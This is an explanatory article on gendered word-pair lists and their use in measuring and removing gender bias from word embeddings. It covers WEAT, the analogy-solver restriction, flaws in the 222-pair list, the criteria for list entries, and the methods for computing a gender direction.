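# Gendered word-pair lists and the removal of gender bias from word embeddings

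## Word vectors and the gender associations they learn

A gendered word-pair list matches male terms with their female counterparts, such as waiter and waitress, king and queen, or he and she. Zhao and colleagues released the best-known long list, with 222 pairs, in 2018. Researchers use such lists to locate gender in word embeddings and remove some of it. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, usually a few hundred numbers. A training program computes each vector from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. Because people wrote the text, the vectors reflect how people write about women and men, including stereotypes. Researchers disagree about how much of the stereotyping they can remove with a pair list, and about whether removing it affects the software that uses the vectors.

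### From text to vectors

The vectors in this literature come mostly from two programs, word2vec and GloVe. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced the word2vec method at Google in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* and reported learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Its skip-gram version gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. Training goes through the text word by word and adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product of the middle word's vector with the vectors of its actual neighbours (a dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results). The exact calculation would weigh each neighbour against the whole vocabulary, which is too slow. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues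 (2013) instead drew a few random words and lowered their dot products with the middle word. Two to five random words can be enough for a large text, and five to twenty for a small one. Training repeatedly moves the vectors of words with similar neighbours, such as doctor and physician, in the same directions, so they end up alike.

GloVe counts first and fits afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tabulated how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole text. They started from the observation that ratios of these frequencies are more informative than the frequencies themselves. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to turn up near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about a twelfth as likely. "Water", which goes with both, had a ratio of 1.36, and "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. Training then looks for the vectors that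 make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, wᵢ is the vector of word i, and cⱼ is the vector of word j when it appears as a neighbour. The single numbers bᵢ and dⱼ account for how common each word is overall. The weight f rises with the count up to 100 and then stays constant, which keeps very rare and very common pairs from dominating the fit. Pennington and colleagues also showed that the skip-gram objective depends on the same table of counts once identical word pairs are grouped. The two programs differ in how they weight and fit those counts.

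The usual way to compare two finished vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Dividing by the lengths |a| and |b| makes the result depend only on the vectors' directions. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, if each word had two numbers instead of three hundred, words with the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96.

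### Analogies, and the answers a solver may not give

Differences between vectors carry meaning too, and the GloVe formula shows why. Subtract the vector for "steam" from the vector for "ice", take the dot product with the neighbour vector for "solid", and the result is roughly the logarithm of that ratio of 8.9. In the same way king − queen records which neighbours favour "king" over "queen", and by how much. If "his" and "beard" favour "king" over "queen" about as strongly as they favour "man" over "woman", then king − queen will lie close to man − woman. Rearranged, that gives the best-known sum in the field:

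king − man + woman ≈ queen

An analogy solver adds and subtracts word vectors, then returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues computed Madrid − Spain + France and got Paris. Pennington and colleagues correctly answered 75% of the questions on a standard test of 19,544 such analogies.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied the same arithmetic to word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, much of the text written by professional journalists. The arithmetic gave "homemaker" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" and "nurse" for "father is to doctor as mother is to x". They also generated 150 word pairs to match she and he, and asked ten US crowd workers about each one. At least half the workers judged 72 of the pairs appropriate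 to gender, such as queen and king, and at least half judged 29 to reflect a stereotype, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon.

These examples were widely repeated, but they have a serious problem because standard solvers cannot return a word from the question. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues mention this restriction in passing, and Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that without it the nearest word is very often one from the question. The software therefore cannot give the answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed the restriction and ran the questions again on the Google News vectors. The answer "homemaker" changed to "computer programmer", and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to x" changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

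The restriction also raises accuracy on analogies that show no bias. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers, accuracy on the standard test fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the solver returned the second term, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The scoring formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for generating pairs has a different weakness: its results depend on a distance threshold and a cut-off on vocabulary size. When Nissim and colleagues varied these two settings, the female counterpart of "doctor" changed between "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" and "doctors".

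The programmer and homemaker example is therefore weaker evidence than people have taken it to be. It shows which word ranks next once the obvious answer is excluded. That gives some information about the vectors, but it does not show that "homemaker" is their best match for a female programmer. Nissim and colleagues state explicitly that the vectors encode human biases, but they object to using analogies to find them.

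### Occupations on the line between he and she

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a plainer test, which needs no solver and bars no answers. They drew a line through the vectors for "he" and "she" and measured how far along it each occupation falls. This measurement is a projection, the part of a vector that lies along a given direction. They left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling gives the gender away. These were the occupations at the two ends, most extreme first:

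| Nearest "she" | Nearest "he" |
|---|---|
| homemaker | maestro |
| nurse | skipper |
| receptionist | protege |
| librarian | philosopher |
| socialite | captain |
| hairdresser | architect |
| nanny | financier |
| bookkeeper | warrior |
| stylist | broadcaster |
| housekeeper | magician |
| interior designer | fighter pilot |
| guidance counselor | boss |

Crowd workers rated the same occupations for stereotype, and their ratings agreed moderately with the projections (a rank correlation of 0.51). The ordering does not depend much on the program or the text, since GloVe vectors from a web crawl ranked the occupations similarly (a correlation of 0.81).

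Counting phrases would miss some of these gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what they find unusual. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "she" than to "he", because it reflects all the words that appear near "nurse", not just the adjective before it.

### Gender by definition and gender by stereotype

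The vectors for "waitress" and "nurse" both lean towards "she", but for different reasons. A waitress is by definition a woman, so a vector for "waitress" without that information would be worse. The definition of "nurse" doesn't include gender, and its vector leans towards "she" because of who does the job and how people write about it. Words like "waitress", "mother" and "king" are gender-definition words, while words like "nurse" and "programmer" are gender-neutral words, even if they are associated with a strong stereotype. Most methods for reducing bias aim to keep the gender in the first group and remove it from the second.

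A word's position on the line between "he" and "she" does not show whether its gender comes from definition or stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words gendered by definition (such as "waitress" and "menswear") and, separately, for words gendered by stereotype (such as "sewing" and "football"). They then guessed each word's gender by checking whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he". The guesses matched the crowd workers' answers for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. People therefore have to supply the distinction themselves, at least for a starting set of words, and word lists are partly a way to do this.

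The distinction is also not always clear. "Nurse" has a single vector that covers both the profession, which is open to anyone, and breastfeeding, which is not. "Maestro" and "protege", near the top of the "he" column, are masculine forms in the languages English took them from, so their position may partly reflect grammar as well as stereotype.

### Measuring the associations

The most common test for associations of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT puts cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. The test needs four word lists. X and Y contain the target words, which it compares, while A and B contain the attribute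 words, which stand for concepts such as male and female. The association of a single word w is the difference between two averages:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

The effect size d then compares the two target sets:

d = [(mean of s(x, A, B) over X) − (mean of s(y, A, B) over Y)] / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

In one of their tests, X holds eight mathematical words, such as "algebra" and "geometry", and Y holds eight words from the arts, such as "poetry" and "dance". A holds eight male terms, such as "he" and "brother", and B holds eight female terms, such as "she" and "sister". Suppose, hypothetically, that "algebra" has an average cosine of 0.20 with the male terms and 0.14 with the female terms. Its association is then +0.06, meaning it is closer to the male terms. If "poetry" scores 0.15 and 0.22, its association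 is −0.07. The effect size d is the difference between the average associations of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all 16 words. It cannot exceed 2.

For the real GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found d = 1.06, with the mathematical words as the more male-associated group. To check whether chance could produce this, the test splits the sixteen target words into two equal groups in all 12,870 possible ways and counts how many splits give a larger difference. Under 2% did (p = 0.018). Word2vec vectors gave nearly the same effect, 0.97. These figures can't be compared with effect sizes from human tests because the "subjects" here are words, not people.

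Some of the associations these tests find match real conditions. Using a version of the test for single words, Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with women, and found a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in the United States in 2015. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, looked for a similar link across 99 countries, using vectors trained separately on each country's tweets from 2018. Government words were more closely associated with female terms in countries where women held more political power, but the relationship was loose (R² = 0.28), and most of the other word groups had almost no relation to political power. An association that matches employment figures can still do harm in a program that ranks individual job applicants.

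Words other than occupations also have gender associations. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) ran the single-word test on the GloVe vocabulary and found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words, and 55% of the 100,000 most frequent, were closer to the male terms than to the female ones.

WEAT reduces many comparisons to one number, so a large d may come from a few words, and the result can change with the choice of words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias.

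### Vectors on their own and vectors in use

WEAT and the projections of occupations onto the line between "he" and "she" are intrinsic measures, meaning that they are computed from the vectors alone. A downstream task is a job that a larger system does using the vectors, such as ranking search results or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for computer science students in which two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and John's page ranks higher because of the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues gave a real example from machine translation. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time rendered a pair of Turkish sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." This shows a stereotype in a working product, but it doesn't show that word vectors caused it.

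A result on an intrinsic measure does not guarantee a similar result in a task, even where gender is not at issue. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors on recent text and compared them with a set from 2014. Their vectors from a large web-based corpus did worse on a test of word similarity, an intrinsic measure, with a correlation with human ratings of 0.47 against 0.54. But a system that finds the names of people, places and organisations in world news did better with the same new vectors, scoring 86.2 against 84.5. A method that improves a WEAT score therefore still needs to be tested in a task.

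Language models, which compute a new vector for a word from the sentence around it, have replaced fixed word vectors in most products, but social scientists still use fixed vectors to study text. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, ranging from fixed word vectors to frontier language models. In all 12, the more abstract terms tended to have male associations.

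## How pair lists are compiled and checked by people

Researchers usually compile their word lists themselves, using dictionary definitions and their own judgment. Their standards for checking the lists vary widely. Crowd workers helped test one set of ten pairs, while a single person reviewed a list of 222. Mistakes matter more for some uses of a list than for others.

### Four uses of a list

Researchers use gendered word lists to find the gender direction, balance pairs, exempt words from debiasing and swap words in text. The gender direction is the line in the vector space along which the male and female members of pairs differ most consistently. Finding it takes only a few pairs, and because the calculation combines them all, including one odd pair or leaving out a good one has a limited effect on the result. The words should be common and differ in little besides gender. Bolukbasi and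 colleagues did not rely on "man" and "woman" alone because "man" also appears in "oh man!" and "man the station".

Hard debiasing, the method that Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, includes a balancing step that requires closely matched pairs, because it makes the two words of each pair identical except for their gender. After balancing, "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as it is to "grandmother". But "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, and balancing removes that difference too. A mismatched pair does more harm, because balancing then removes the differences between two words that mean different things. If a pair is missing from the list, its two words keep whatever differences they had.

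Hard debiasing also removes the gender direction from every word except those on an exempt list, such as "king" and "waitress". The words on this list do not need to be in pairs. If a researcher forgets "waitress", its vector loses the information that a waitress is a woman, and adding "nurse" by mistake leaves the stereotype that nurses are women in its vector.

Errors in a pair list matter most when the list is used to swap words in text. In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers add copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that the data contains both "He is a software developer" and "She is a software developer". A bad pair can produce a bad sentence wherever one of its words appears. A missing pair produces half-swapped sentences such as "She is my uncle". Even with a good pair, the swap may require a program that analyzes grammar, since "her" becomes "his"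 in "her car" but "him" in "I saw her".

### Ten pairs and a crowd test

Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs to find the gender direction. They wanted words whose definitions differ mainly in gender, but they gave no rule for choosing these ten over others, such as aunt and uncle. To check each pair against other people's sense of gender, they asked US crowd workers for at least ten words of each of four kinds: male by definition, female by definition, male by stereotype and female by stereotype. They then took the 50 words of each kind that workers had suggested most often.

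They then sorted these words with each pair in turn, in the same way as with "she" and "he". These are the shares of words that each pair put on the same side as the crowd workers had:

| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
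| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

The ten pairs averaged 88% on the definitional words and 86% on the stereotypical ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Each set has only 100 words, so a gap of two or three points is a difference of two or three words, and the order among the best pairs means little.

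The pair "Mary" and "John" misclassified a quarter of the definitional words, perhaps because names carry associations with religion, age and famous people as well as gender. The pair "female" and "male" scored lowest on the stereotypical words. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that the vector for "male" itself leans towards the female end of the gender direction, and they speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" are the cause.

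High accuracy on stereotypical words is an advantage for hard debiasing, which can only remove stereotypes that lie along the gender direction. A direction that captured definitions but missed stereotypes would leave those stereotypes in place.

The test is weaker as a check on what people mean by gender, because the form showed workers the researchers' own distinction between definition and stereotype. It listed "king" and "dude" as male by definition and "nurse" and "pink" as female by stereotype. It also listed "menswear" as male by definition, although the researchers treated clothing words as neutral when they drew up their list of exempt words. The test also covered only the ten pairs. The paper gives examples of the pairs used for balancing, such as grandmother–grandfather and guy–gal, but no full list. The researchers chose the exempt words themselves.

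### 218 words from dictionary definitions

To find the exempt words, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton University that gives a short definition for each sense of a word. They started with 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases from the Google News vectors. They kept every word whose definition contained one of fourteen terms, in the singular or plural:

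- female, male, woman, man, girl, boy
- sister, brother, daughter, son
- grandmother, grandfather, wife, husband

If a word had several senses, the researchers used the definition of the most frequent one. The search returned hundreds of words, including some plainly neutral ones such as "mating", whose definition mentions a male and a female. The researchers went through the results by hand and kept the clearly gendered words. They had web search in mind as an application, so they meant to treat doubtful words as neutral. For example, WordNet defines "vest" as a men's undergarment, but they left it out because people of every gender wear vests. They ended up with 218 words, less than 1% of the vocabulary.

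The method finds female terms more easily than male ones. "Actress", "waitress", "heroine" and "hostess" are on the list, but "actor", "waiter", "hero" and "host" are not. This is probably because dictionaries define an actress as a female actor and an actor as a person who acts. Hard debiasing therefore removes gender from "waiter" but leaves it in "waitress". This may have changed one of the analogies that the researchers generated from the vectors. The program matched "heroine" with "hero" before debiasing and with "protagonist" afterwards.

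Bolukbasi and colleagues did not always follow their own rule about doubtful words. They mention "beard" and "estrogen" as words with exceptions, since some women have beards and men's bodies contain a little estrogen, but both words are on the list. So are "viagra", "obstetrics", "dowry", "barbershop" and "deer". They say that the choice of words is subjective and that users should ideally adapt it to their own application.

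The full set of Google News vectors covers three million words and phrases, too many to sort by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the 218 words and ran it on the rest of the vocabulary, which brought the total to 6,449 gender-specific words. Its overall accuracy was well above 99%, but a program that labelled every word neutral would also score 99%, because gendered words are so rare. When the researchers gave gendered and neutral words equal weight, accuracy was 95%. The F-score, which combines the share of gendered words that the classifier found with the share of its finds that were correct, was only 0.63, so many of the 6,449 words are probably mistakes. Any neutral word included by mistake keeps its stereotype.

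### The 222 pairs

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, criticised this use of a classifier because its mistakes carry over into every later step. They instead sorted words into male-definition, female-definition and gender-neutral groups by their WordNet definitions. Their method, GN-GloVe, uses these groups to train word vectors with gender concentrated in one reserved coordinate. It also uses a set of word pairs to estimate a gender direction during training.

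The paper calls those pairs "predefined" but does not state how many there are, who matched the male terms with the female ones, or whether anyone else checked the result. Zhao and colleagues put their seed words (the words that define gender for the method) in a folder of the project's online repository, but its front page does not explain how they chose them. This is a serious gap because they write that their method will work in any language for which someone provides such a list.

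Most of the public information about the list comes from people who reused it. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, counted 222 pairs and used them as their reference list for gender. They chose the list because it was long, was often used in other studies, and contained some common shorter lists, including the one from Caliskan and colleagues.

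The *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, includes a list of 222 pairs that is almost certainly the same list Görge and colleagues printed. Both lists have the same length and share odd misspellings, such as "mentleman" (for gentleman) and "barnoesses" (for baronesses). The misspellings therefore predate both copies.

Hugging Face describes the entries as common nouns with a masculine and a feminine variant. Most of them are, but the copy also has pronouns, animals, body parts, hormones, medicines and buildings. Some of the matches are hard to explain:

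| Male column | Female column |
|---|---|
| cialis | viagra |
| beard | toque |
| andrology | obstetrics |
| macho | effeminate |
| barbershop | hair salon |
| prostatic utricle | womb |

Viagra and Cialis are both drugs for erectile dysfunction, a toque is a hat, and "effeminate" usually describes men.

These entries may have come from the earlier list of 218 exempt words by Bolukbasi and colleagues. That list includes "Viagra", "beard", "obstetrics", "macho", "barbershop", "womb", "dowry", "deer" and "prostate", all of which have partners in the 222 pairs. The match between "Viagra" and "Cialis" also appears among the she–he analogies that their program generated from the debiased vectors, and Kai-Wei Chang worked on both papers. It looks as if someone took the exempt words, which had never needed partners, and found a partner for each, sometimes with a program's help. Zhao and colleagues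 do not confirm this, and the exempt words can't be the only source, since they don't include titles such as "abbot" and "marquis". But this origin would explain why the list of pairs contains so many words that have no natural counterpart.

These entries do little harm on a list of exempt words, since few people would object if "womb" kept its gender. They are more harmful when a researcher averages the differences between the male and female words of each pair to find a gender direction, as Zhao and colleagues did. A plain average gives beard–toque as much weight as he–she. A program that swaps words in text would use the same pair to replace "beard" with "toque", a kind of hat.

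### Six criteria for a good entry

Antoniak and Mimno argued in *Bad Seeds* (2021) that researchers compile seed words inconsistently and should check them thoroughly before using them for measurement. They found that the choice, order and pairing of the words could all make measurements unstable. Other researchers tried to reproduce these findings in *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022).

Görge and colleagues turned advice of this kind into rules. They wanted lists for counting how often a text mentions women and men and for swapping words in it. They complained that existing lists were often short, contained animal terms such as bull and cow, and sometimes used stereotyped words such as "nurse" to stand for women. In their scheme, a word should meet six criteria:

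1. It is a label that people use for a demographic group or for a member of the group.
2. It is linguistically correct, including its spelling.
3. It is unambiguous, so it refers to that group and no other.
4. It is free of associations such as professions or character traits, which rules out "nurse" for women and "peaceful" for Buddhists.
5. It is simple. A program that counts words would find "male developer" once as a phrase and again as "male".
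6. It is not a proper name, since names such as Jordan are ambiguous.

The last criterion would exclude Mary–John, which did poorly on the definitional words in the crowd test.

Görge and colleagues also recommend that a list include both members of each pair and both singular and plural forms, and that it be extended until extra words stop changing the result. When they added gender words in order of frequency, the score they used to compare male and female mentions had nearly settled by the thirtieth word, and each later word changed it by less than 0.00001. A few words such as "he" and "she" make up most of the count. Longer lists are still useful for finding every sentence that mentions a woman or a man.

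One annotator from the research team applied the criteria to the 222 pairs and kept 171. Nobody else repeated the work, so it is not known how often a second person would have agreed.

The annotator's decisions were not always consistent. The 171 pairs still include "mentleman", "barnoesses" and "adultor", which fail the second criterion. They include the misspelled "gods–godesses" but not "god–goddess", which is in Hugging Face's copy of the original. The pair "grooms–brides" appears twice, as it does in Hugging Face's copy. "Patriarch–matriarch" is missing from the 171 pairs but appears in a second list that Görge and colleagues generated with a language model and checked in the same way.

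A misspelled word like "mentleman" rarely affects word counts, since it almost never occurs in real text, but it matters more when a program uses the list to swap gendered words. The list pairs "lady" with four male words: "gentleman", "lord", "fella" and "mentleman". A program that picked one of them at random would write "mentleman" in about a quarter of the sentences where it replaced "lady".

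### Hard cases

Whether a word pair belongs on a list depends on what the list is for. "Bull" and "cow" are not labels for people, so Görge and colleagues are right to reject them for counting mentions of men and women. They are reasonable as exempt words, because a bull is male by definition, and Bolukbasi and colleagues kept "bull" for that purpose. They are a poor choice for finding a gender direction, because "bull" is also used in financial news and the difference between the two vectors would partly reflect the stock market. Swapping them would also cause errors, such as changing "bull market" to "cow market".

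Görge and colleagues removed "manageress" from their generated list as archaic and "manager" as ambiguous, since a manager can be anyone. This is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to many pairs that they kept. People often call a woman an actor, a host or a priest, and all three words remain in the male column of the 171 pairs. "Governor" is there too, opposite "governess", although a governor runs a state and a governess teaches children in a private house. English often uses the male form as the general term and adds an ending for women. Applying the third criterion strictly would therefore remove a large part of any pair list, while applying it loosely leaves words in the male column that often refer to women.

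Several other survivors are odd matches:

- **Bloke and wench.** "Bloke" is a casual British word for a man. "Wench" is old-fashioned and usually belittling, and it once commonly meant a servant. Swapping them would turn two blokes in a pub into two wenches in a pub.
- **Tailor and seamstress.** Both are occupations, which the fourth criterion rules out, and nothing in the definition of "tailor" excludes women.
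- **Priest and nun.** A nun is the counterpart of a monk, and the list has that pair as well. It also has priest–priestess. Balancing priest and nun would remove the difference between someone who leads services and someone who lives in a religious order.
- **Baritone and mezzo.** As voices they are a fair match, since each is the middle range for its sex. But they describe singing, and "baritone" is also the name of a brass instrument.

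These pairs probably have little effect on the gender direction if a researcher uses all 171 pairs in the list, because the ordinary pairs outweigh them. But they are unsuitable for balancing or swapping without further checks. A researcher who reuses the list for a new purpose therefore needs to reread it with that purpose in mind, even if someone else has already validated it.

### A list from a language model

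Görge and colleagues also tried generating a list with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3-70B. They gave the models their criteria and some good and bad examples, and asked for 300 words per group in each of 15 runs. After removing duplicates, they compared the results with the 171 pairs. They then dropped any words in GPT-4.1's list that never occurred in a 50-million-token collection of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles, and selected the 300 pairs with the most frequent male terms and the 300 with the most frequent female terms. The two selections overlapped heavily, leaving 324 distinct pairs, of which the annotator kept 142.

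| List | Female words | Found in the 171 pairs | Male words | Found in the 171 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, unchecked | 589 | 90 (53%) | 426 | 92 (54%) |
| GPT-4.1, unchecked | 1,154 | 136 (80%) | 1,358 | 144 (84%) |
| GPT-4.1, selected and checked | 142 | 96 (56%) | 142 | 95 (56%) |

The percentages are shares of the 171 reference words on each side. GPT-4.1 covered far more of them than Llama did, but it also produced two to three times as many words. Of the words GPT-4.1 produced, 12% of the female ones and 11% of the male ones matched the reference list, compared with 15% and 22% for Llama. Misspelled entries in the reference list, such as "barnoesses", also lower both models' scores, since neither model would be expected to produce them.

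The human check removed 182 of the 324 pairs (56%), even though the model's instructions included the criteria. Görge and colleagues conclude that the model saves time but that a person still has to review the result. The final list matches only a little over half of the reference list, mainly because it leaves out rare words. The words it adds, such as "sister-in-law" and "half-brother", are more frequent in the test collection than the reference words it lacks, so they affect a count more.

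The review missed some problems in this list too. Nearly all the pairs have the male term first, but the list includes "bride–groom" and "brides–grooms" alongside the correct "groom–bride" and "grooms–brides". A program that reads the first column as male would treat "bride" and "brides" as male terms. Word order doesn't affect Bolukbasi and colleagues' calculation of the gender direction. But in the average that Zhao and colleagues used, which subtracts the female vector from the male one, each reversed pair would cancel out the correct one.

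Another entry, "prior–prioress", may be worse for counting. A prior is the head of a religious house, but in ordinary text "prior" is nearly always an adjective, as in "prior year". A simple count would treat each of those uses as a mention of a man. Someone checking the pairs could easily accept this one, because "prior" is spelled correctly and has a female counterpart. Checking how the word is used in real sentences would have caught the problem.

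### Ratings from six coders

*Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN*, a study of whether men are the default kind of person in English, used a more careful procedure to choose its words for women, men and people in general. The researchers started from the gender dictionaries of LIWC, a text-analysis program that psychologists use, and removed terms that were too narrow, such as "aunt". They then added synonyms from WordNet, which gave them 32 words for men and 33 for women.

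Six trained coders, who did not know the research question, rated each word from 1 (not a good fit) to 9 (a good fit). Their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. "Women," "men" and "he" all scored 9.00, but "she" scored only 7.83. "Lassie" scored 6.00, and "fella" scored 5.33, the lowest of all the gender words.

The coders also suggested new words, and the researchers included any that at least two coders had proposed, which added "femme". Finally, they filled in eight missing counterparts, such as "schoolgirls" to go with "schoolboys", bringing the lists to 36 words for men and 38 for women. The researchers later repeated their comparisons with each word left out in turn, to check whether any single word was responsible for the findings.

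The ratings didn't eliminate any words, because none scored below the middle of the scale, and the researchers added more words at the end without having them rated. But the ratings are on record, so a reader can see that "fella" is a weaker choice than "man" and rerun the study without it. The list of 222 pairs doesn't allow this, because it gives bloke–wench and he–she equal standing.

The procedure would not transfer directly to pair lists, because the coders judged how well each word fitted the idea of "men" or "women", not whether two words were counterparts. "Priest" and "nun" could each score fairly well and still make a bad pair. To check pairs for balancing or swapping, coders would have to judge each pair as a whole, preferably with example sentences.

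### Gender beyond two columns

All these lists sort gendered words into male and female, which leaves no place for non-binary people. The gender direction calculated from them runs between the male and female words, so removing it does not specifically address how the vectors represent people who are neither. Zhao and colleagues left gender beyond the binary to future work. Görge and colleagues say they recognise non-binary genders, but they use two categories for practicality and for comparability with earlier research, most of which did the same.

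Non-binary people are hard to include in word lists because few English words refer specifically to them. The best-known pronoun for them, "they", is far more common in other uses. The coders in the "people = men" study rated it 8.83 out of 9 as a word for people in general. A program that only counts words cannot pick out the cases where "they" means one non-binary person. The mathematics allows more than two groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined hard debiasing for sets of words of any size, and Görge and colleagues made lists for five religions and three age groups.

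Comparability is a weaker reason to keep the existing categories. It helps readers compare studies, but it applies equally to every later study, so the categories would never change if researchers always followed it.

One partial answer is to add neutral terms, such as "server" beside "waiter" and "waitress". Similarly, in 2024 Bartl and Leavy replaced gendered terms with neutral ones, and "he" and "she" with "they", in a version of the text collection that Görge and colleagues later used. These replacements make the text exclude fewer people, but they do not measure or correct what a model has learned about non-binary people in particular.

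Pair lists also treat gender as a property of words, although speakers can use the same word for people of different genders. "Guys" is in the male column, but many people say it to mixed groups. This problem is hard to avoid in a word embedding, which has a single vector for all uses of "guys". Someone who swaps words in text can treat each use separately, because the rest of the sentence may show whom the word refers to.

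Bolukbasi and colleagues gave "penis" as an example of a word that is male by definition, and one of the 222 pairs matches it with "vagina". This equates gender with anatomy, which is wrong for many transgender people. The criteria of Görge and colleagues exclude words for body parts, but only because they are not labels for people.

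## From a pair list to a gender direction

A researcher has to turn a pair list into a gender direction before measuring or removing gender in a word embedding. The three common ways to compute this direction tend to agree when they start from the same well-chosen pairs. The choice of pairs matters more, because different pairs can give the same occupation opposite genders. In one recent study, using different pairs reversed the sign of a correlation.

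### Three ways to compute the direction

For pair i on the list, let mᵢ be the male word's vector, fᵢ the female word's vector, and dᵢ = mᵢ − fᵢ their difference. Researchers usually scale every word vector to length 1 first, and scale the finished gender direction g to length 1 too. A word leans male if its vector's dot product with g is positive, and female if it is negative. Some papers use fᵢ − mᵢ instead, which only swaps the signs.

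The simplest method uses a single pair:

g = (he − she) / |he − she|

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations this way. The method's weakness is that g includes every difference between the two words, not just gender.

Averaging over several pairs dilutes these other differences:

g = d̄ / |d̄|, where d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Guilbeault and Desikan used this formula for English, with the pairs man–woman, him–her, he–she, male–female and boy–girl. The average of the differences equals the average male vector minus the average female vector, so how the words are paired doesn't affect the result, as long as every word is in the right column. An odd pair such as priest and nun affects the result only because each word's vector is included in its column's average.

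The third method is principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most. Bolukbasi and colleagues first compute the midpoint of each pair, (mᵢ + fᵢ)/2, and subtract it from both words. Each pair then becomes two points, dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, on opposite sides of zero. The first principal component of all these points is the unit vector g that makes this sum as large as possible:

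(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (dₙ · g)²

Squaring gives pairs with long differences more weight than they have in the average, and it means that reversing a pair does not change the result. The component's sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which end is male. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, stacked the differences into a matrix and took its top singular vector, which gives the same line. Researchers can keep two or more components to get a gender subspace instead of a single direction, but they typically use one.

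### A worked example

Two coordinates are enough to compare the methods. Suppose that the first coordinate mostly records gender and the second records something unrelated, such as how formal a word is. A list of three pairs gives these differences:

d₁ = (1.0, 0.2), d₂ = (0.8, −0.2), d₃ = (0.9, 0.3)

The directions that follow from them, scaled to length 1, are:

| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
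| First pair alone | (0.98, 0.20) |
| Second pair alone | (0.97, −0.24) |
| Third pair alone | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Mean of the differences | (0.99, 0.11) |
| Principal component, each pair centred on its own midpoint | (0.99, 0.13) |
| Principal component, after subtracting the mean difference | (0.29, 0.96) |

The three differences add up to (2.7, 0.3), so their mean is (0.9, 0.1). Its length is about 0.91, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.11). For the pair-centred component, the sum of the differences' squared projections onto a unit vector (a, b) is 2.45a² + 0.62ab + 0.17b². This sum is largest at about (0.99, 0.13), where it reaches 2.49. The squared lengths of the three differences add up to 2.62, so this direction accounts for 95% of the total.

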